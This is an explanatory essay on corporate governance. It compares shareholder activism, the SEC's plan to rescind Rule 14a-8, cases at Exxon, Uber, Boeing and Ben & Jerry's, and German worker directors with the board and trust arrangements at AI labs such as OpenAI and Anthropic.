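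Researchers agree less on whether activism is growing. The investment bank Lazard counted 184 new campaigns worldwide in the first half of 2026, the most in any six-month period. Barclays (2026) found that activists won 71 seats in that half-year, 17% fewer than a year earlier. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) found that campaigns at the 3,000 or so American companies it covers had fallen by nearly 75% since 2024. The researchers evidently define a campaign differently, so the totals are a poor guide to the trend.

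A settlement doesn't always end the dispute. In February 2024 the activist fund Elliott and the oil refiner Phillips 66 agreed on a new director. Elliott contested the board election the next year and won two of the four seats it sought. In March 2026 the company appointed two more directors after further talks with Elliott.

Companies settle boardroom contests because both sides can estimate how the big funds would vote, and the company may decide it would rather give up one seat than risk losing two. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' votes decide the result in advance, so the companies don't have this reason to bargain. OpenAI's directors did bargain in 2023, but they were estimating how many employees would leave rather than how shareholders would vote.

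### The SEC's plan to drop its rule on shareholder proposals

A shareholder who cannot win a board seat, or doesn't want one, can still submit a proposal for other investors to vote on. An SEC rule from 1942, now called Rule 14a-8, requires companies to print eligible proposals in their proxy statements, so the shareholder doesn't have to pay to contact every other investor.

Until recently, a company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal out of its proxy statement asked SEC staff whether they agreed it could, and usually accepted the answer. In November 2025 the staff stopped judging most of these requests and instead said they had no objection if the company stated that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. On 14 August 2026 they stopped responding altogether, according to Brady, Breheny and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal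 Process*.

Companies did not rush to exclude shareholder proposals in the 2026 season. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore counted 622 proposals filed in the first half of the year; 398 went to a vote and 30 won a majority. Shareholders sued over six exclusions. Three cases settled, two went largely in the companies' favor and one in the shareholder's, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). AT&T, for example, quickly agreed to include a proposal from New York pension funds on workforce diversity data.

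Shareholders voted on 15 AI proposals and rejected all of them. Proposals on practical matters, such as the energy and water that AI uses or how companies handle data, averaged between 10% and 22% support. Proposals for new oversight structures generally got between 0% and 4%. Alphabet's shareholders were therefore fairly typical when they rejected a proposal to give a board committee formal responsibility for AI.

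On 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that Congress had never given it the power to make the rule and that the rule intruded on state law. It answered the objection that the rule had lasted more than 80 years by saying that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority", as National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* reports. Without the rule, state law and each company's charter and bylaws would decide whether the company must print a shareholder's proposal. If they didn't require it, shareholders would generally have to send out their own proxy materials, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*.

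A second change would make those separate mailings less effective. At present, a shareholder who contacts enough other investors can stop the company from using the general authority on its proxy cards to vote against the proposal. Under the SEC's plan, the company could use that authority on any card where the investor had not ticked a box to refuse it.

The comment period on the SEC's proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8 ended on 20 November. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026), in *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*, thinks approval is likely because every sitting commissioner is a Republican appointee, but says opponents might sue. Corso (2026), in *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits*, reports that some commenters warned that shareholders would sue companies more often if they could no longer put proposals on the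 ballot. In early December, the campaigner McRitchie was preparing opponents to lobby Congress (*Lobby Day*, 2026). The 2027 season will probably run under the old rule, but without SEC staff to judge disputes over excluded proposals.

Companies can voluntarily keep shareholders' right to submit proposals. Microsoft agreed to preserve it through 2027 in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that has made the same request at Procter & Gamble and Oracle (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). At Alphabet and Meta, shareholders could get such a promise only if the board offered it or the founders voted for it. Anthropic's new shareholders may never get to use the federal rule. It requires them to hold shares for at least a year, so anyone who bought in the November 2026 offering will not qualify until November 2027,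 and the rule may be gone by then.

### Exxon: three seats for a tiny stake

In December 2020, a new hedge fund called Engine No. 1 began a campaign at the oil company Exxon Mobil. The fund owned about 0.02% of the shares, worth roughly $40 million. Exxon lost more than $22 billion that year. The fund argued that Exxon had no credible plan for a world that used less oil, and that its board lacked independent directors with experience in the energy industry. It nominated four people with that experience.

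Exxon fought Engine No. 1's campaign and appointed new directors of its own choosing. But the pension fund for California's teachers supported the activists early, and the three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, each backed at least two of the activists' four nominees. In May 2021 three of the nominees won seats on the 12-member board. Engine No. 1 spent about $12.5 million on the campaign.

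The fund won because it made a financial argument as well as a climate one, at a company that had performed badly for years. Exxon later promised to bring net emissions from its own operations to zero by 2050. It also bought Pioneer, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion, so the new directors did not turn it away from oil. With three of the 12 board seats, they could ask for better plans but could not choose the company's strategy.

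The investors behind the shareholder proposal at Alphabet on government use of AI held more than twice the percentage stake that Engine No. 1 held in Exxon, and they asked only for a report. The proposal lost by a wide margin, and Alphabet's founders could have outvoted all the other shareholders anyway. Exxon's new directors also had more security than Christiano has at OpenAI, because shareholders had elected them and their fellow directors could not simply vote them out.

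### Uber: investors against a founder

In June 2017 five large investors in Uber demanded that its co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign. The company had been through months of scandal, including an inquiry into sexual harassment. Together the five investors held about 40% of the votes, and Kalanick resigned as chief executive within a day. He kept his seat on the board and the right to fill two empty seats.

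Benchmark, one of the five, sued Kalanick in Delaware that August, claiming that he had gained control of those seats a year earlier by hiding misconduct from investors. The judge sent the case to private arbitration. In September Kalanick filled both seats without consulting the rest of the board, which shows how useful the right to fill an empty seat can be in a board dispute.

The board then agreed to a package of changes that depended on a new investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank. Uber would end the extra votes attached to some shares and enlarge the board to 17, reducing the weight of Kalanick's seats. When the investment closed in January 2018, Benchmark dropped its lawsuit and Kalanick sold some of his shares. He left the board at the end of 2019.

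More than 1,000 Uber employees signed a petition to bring Kalanick back, but they were a small part of the workforce and no other company had offered to hire them all. At OpenAI, most employees supported Altman, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Uber's investors had votes, contracts and a buyer whose money gave each side a reason to settle, while OpenAI's investors had no votes and wanted Altman to stay. The comparison suggests that a board or investor group can remove a popular founder if it has people ready to support the decision afterwards, and that supervoting shares are not always permanent. Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, however, Kalanick did not have a majority of the votes.

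### Boeing: a safety director by lawsuit

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Pension funds in New York and Colorado led a derivative suit on Boeing's behalf. Before suing, shareholders used their legal right to inspect company records, which gave them evidence of what the board had and had not discussed.

In September 2021 a Delaware judge let the main claim against Boeing's directors proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no system for hearing about serious problems from staff. The judge relied on *Marchand*, an earlier case about contaminated ice cream.

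The directors settled two months later without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to:

- appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety within a year;
- keep at least three directors with such experience;
- give employees who do safety certification work an ombudsperson to whom they could take concerns;
- keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate.

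In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The new directors may have prevented other problems, but the accident shows how removed a board is from the work on a factory floor. David Robinson's complaint about the safety culture at OpenAI also concerned the gap between a board and daily work.

OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general is more like Boeing's settlement than a proxy contest. In both settlements, outsiders used the law to require a particular kind of director but let the board choose the person. Boeing's shareholders could sue only after people had died, but the attorneys general acted in advance because a charity needed to know they would not block its restructuring. Anthropic's shareholders can now sue in the same way Boeing's did, though in 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to inspect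 records, mostly to formal board materials.

### Worker directors in Germany

No major AI lab gives its employees board seats, but German law requires employee seats at most large German companies. Executives on a management board run the company, and a supervisory board appoints and dismisses them. Workers choose a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees in Germany, and half in those with more than 2,000. Even when workers choose half the board, the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties.

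In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared similar German firms founded before and after August 1994, when Germany stopped requiring new small stock corporations to give workers a third of board seats. Older firms still had to. The researchers found that firms with worker directors invested more, with no effect on wages and no sign of lower profits. This is good evidence against opponents' prediction that workers would take money that would otherwise have gone into investment, at least for small firms where workers hold a third of the seats.

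Worker representation appears to be worse for shareholders in larger companies. *Capital, Labor and the Firm* (Gorton and Schmid, 2004) found that the stock market valued companies where workers had half the board seats about 31% below those where they had a third. The companies with equal representation also tended to be bigger, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gap representation caused. *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (Kim, Maug and Schneider, 2018) found that equal representation protected skilled workers' jobs when their industry shrank, in exchange for wages about 3% lower.

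Worker directors in Germany seem to protect jobs, as one would expect of employees, and are not known for stopping products they consider dangerous. An AI lab's employees might well vote for a quick release if most of their wealth was in its shares. The stronger argument for a staff seat at a lab is that a worker director sees board papers and can tell the other directors what staff are worried about. German law also forbids employers to penalise worker directors for doing the job. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had no board seat, and DeepMind's staff cannot get one by winning union recognition in Britain.

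### Ben & Jerry's: directors who protected a mission

When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the company's social mission and brand. Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, and the directors in the other nine chose their own colleagues and successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

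Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their conflicts private for about 20 years. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Their conflict became public in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer. The board had decided that selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory was inconsistent with the company's values. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement saying the company would stay in Israel, and the board complained to NBC News.

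Several American states sold Unilever securities in protest. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream there, including in the territories, and the directors sued. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream business into a separate company, Magnum. That December Ben & Jerry's removed its board chair, Anuradha Mittal, as it introduced new term limits.

OpenAI's directors in 2023 had broader power than Ben & Jerry's board, since they could dismiss the chief executive. But both boards made decisions within their formal authority and lost because other people controlled what the business needed. At Ben & Jerry's, those people were the owner and the executives it had appointed. Anthropic's trustees may one day face the same difficulty.

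### The case against mission guardians

Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who criticised Anthropic's trust, and his colleague Idan Reiter developed these comparisons into a general argument in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the paper EIN Presswire summarised. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors to protect a purpose that conflicts sharply with profit. By their count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have had such guardians.

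Founders appoint guardians because they don't trust directors chosen by investors to protect the public. A company can reward people for profit by paying them in shares, but it has no similar way to reward them for "benefiting humanity", which is hard to define and harder to measure. Guardians therefore gain little from doing the job well, and investors cannot remove them if they do it badly.

Earlier critics concluded that guardians would do too little. The company depends on funders, business partners, its founders and employees paid in shares, all of whom push it towards profit. A guardian with no strong reason to resist will tend to give way.

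Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but add that guardians may do too much. Nothing stops guardians from taking an expensive stand that also damages the mission, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the territories, but the sales became permanent. OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company's value for its investors, and researchers whom Fried and Reiter describe as the most safety-minded later left and started competing companies.

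As a remedy, they favour a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. They expect future companies to copy this feature from Anthropic, though they admit it also weakens guardians. They warn regulators against relying on guardians at one or two labs, since competitors without guardians would take whatever business those labs gave up. Fortune (2026) reported on the paper in the week Anthropic confidentially filed to go public.

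### A reply to the paper

The general claim rests on two failures, at OpenAI and the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. Of the three companies, only these two had guardians whom Fried and Reiter consider fully protected from investors, and Ben & Jerry's guardians worked for two decades without an open conflict. Two cases are enough to show that such guardians can fail, but not how often they do. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such guardians might work well in other companies, and that they don't know whether OpenAI's are good for society. They also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

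The sample is small partly because the definition excludes Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that a foundation controls, and the chocolate maker Hershey, since those foundations' missions fit investors' interests well. It also excludes Bosch and Patagonia because they have no outside investors to override. These exclusions make sense for studying open conflict, but they also remove the companies where people with a mission have held control for a long time without much trouble.

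Both failures also have other explanations. WilmerHale's review attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety. If so, the dismissal looks more like an ordinary board removing a chief executive and preparing badly for the reaction. It is also hard to say whether OpenAI became less safe as a result, because nobody knows what it would have done under a different chief executive. The authors say only that it "may well have been rendered less safe".

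Unilever's chief executive left and the company lost billions in market value during the ice-cream dispute. The dispute was embarrassing and expensive, but it probably caused only part of that loss. In January 2022, Unilever also failed in an unpopular attempt to buy a consumer-health business for about £50 billion, which upset many of the same shareholders.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) takes the opposite view of the Ben & Jerry's case, arguing that the danger is a parent company that nobody can check. The outcome gives that view some support. Unilever sold the rights over the directors' objections, and the company later ousted their chair. The guardians could start a fight but lacked the power to win it, so they were less protected than "fully insulated" suggests. One possible response, the opposite of a kill switch, is to give guardians more control over operations.

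The strongest objection to the paper is that cost to investors should not be the main test. If an AI model could cause a disaster, guardians might be worth having even if they sometimes cost shareholders billions of dollars by mistake. The paper acknowledges that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity. The objection does not refute its claim that guardians can defeat their own purpose, and that claim is the most useful part of the paper for anyone who takes such a seat. Before acting, guardians need to know who will run the business, explain the decision and refuse to leave.

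Anthropic's listing has also changed the paper's best example, a kill switch that investors controlled. Since the listing, any one of the co-founders can stop investors from using it. This matters to anyone who bought shares because of the switch.

### The rules side by side

The table shows how a dispute over board seats would normally proceed.

| | Ordinary listed company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX |
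|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | All shareholders, usually with one vote per share | The Foundation's directors; other investors have a limited power to help remove a company director | The trust for four seats; shareholders for three, with a founder majority | All shareholders, but the founders hold most of the votes |
| What must become public | Candidates, the activist's holdings and costs, the result | Very little; the attorneys general get notice of some changes | The usual filings for shareholder votes; the trustees have no known duty to explain their choices | The usual filings |
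| How long it takes | Three to six months from nomination to vote | No timetable; five days in 2023, about a year for the 2025 settlement | An annual meeting for the shareholders' seats; no known timetable for the trust | An annual meeting |
| Who decides | The other shareholders; a court if the sides disagree about the rules | Sitting directors, with two attorneys general watching | The trustees and the founders | The founders |
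| What the loser can do next | Try again next year, sue or sell | Complain to an attorney general, go to the press or resign | Sell, sue with a large enough stake or write to the trustees | Sell or sue, though suing is very hard at SpaceX |

An ordinary boardroom contest ends on a set date, and the losers know when they can try again. Both sides must also put their case in writing before the vote. OpenAI's directors might have been better prepared in 2023 if the law had required them to file even five pages of reasons. But a board sometimes needs to dismiss a chief executive quickly and in secret, and a six-month public campaign would give an executive accused of misleading directors time to remove evidence or the board's allies.

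### Tools the labs lack, and tools only they have

Of the labs, OpenAI lacks the most tools that investors use in ordinary boardroom contests. An outside investor cannot nominate a director, buy enough shares on the market to win a vote, or make the company explain why a director resigned. If OpenAI went public, most of the disclosure rules would apply to it, but investors still could not force a contested election as long as the Foundation keeps its special shares.

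Anthropic already has the filings and the lawsuits. An activist investor could nominate candidates for the three seats that shareholders elect, but they would lose unless the founders agreed to them. The investor could not nominate anyone for the trust's four seats. A hostile takeover, the usual threat to a badly performing board, is impossible without the support of the co-founders and the trust.

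Alphabet and Meta have nearly every ordinary tool on paper, and lawsuits there have produced real concessions, but neither company holds a vote the founders could lose. Some controlled companies do, such as the supermarket chain Ingles Markets, where ordinary shareholders vote separately to elect about a quarter of the board. One of the six contests that went to a vote in 2026 was over a seat there. Alphabet could adopt the same rule without ending its founders' control. SpaceX lacks more of the ordinary tools, including a board that can dismiss the chief executive.

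The labs have some unusual governance tools. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a product on its own, and two states oversee its powers. Committees at ordinary companies, including the one Boeing set up for aircraft safety, normally report to a full board that can overrule them. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let in outside evaluators who may publish criticism, whereas a financial auditor publishes an opinion only on the accounts.

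Of the labs' governance arrangements, Anthropic's trust is the most similar to those found in ordinary companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about 77% of the votes at Novo Nordisk with about 28% of the shares. In October 2025, seven of the company's directors, including the chair, announced they would leave after the foundation demanded bigger changes to the board than they would accept. A foundation can therefore replace most of a board without the staff walking out. But this foundation owned a large part of the company, and the dispute was about recovering lost sales, so shareholders and employees had little reason to fear its aims. Anthropic's trustees own nothing in the company, and their hardest decision would be to reduce its earnings.
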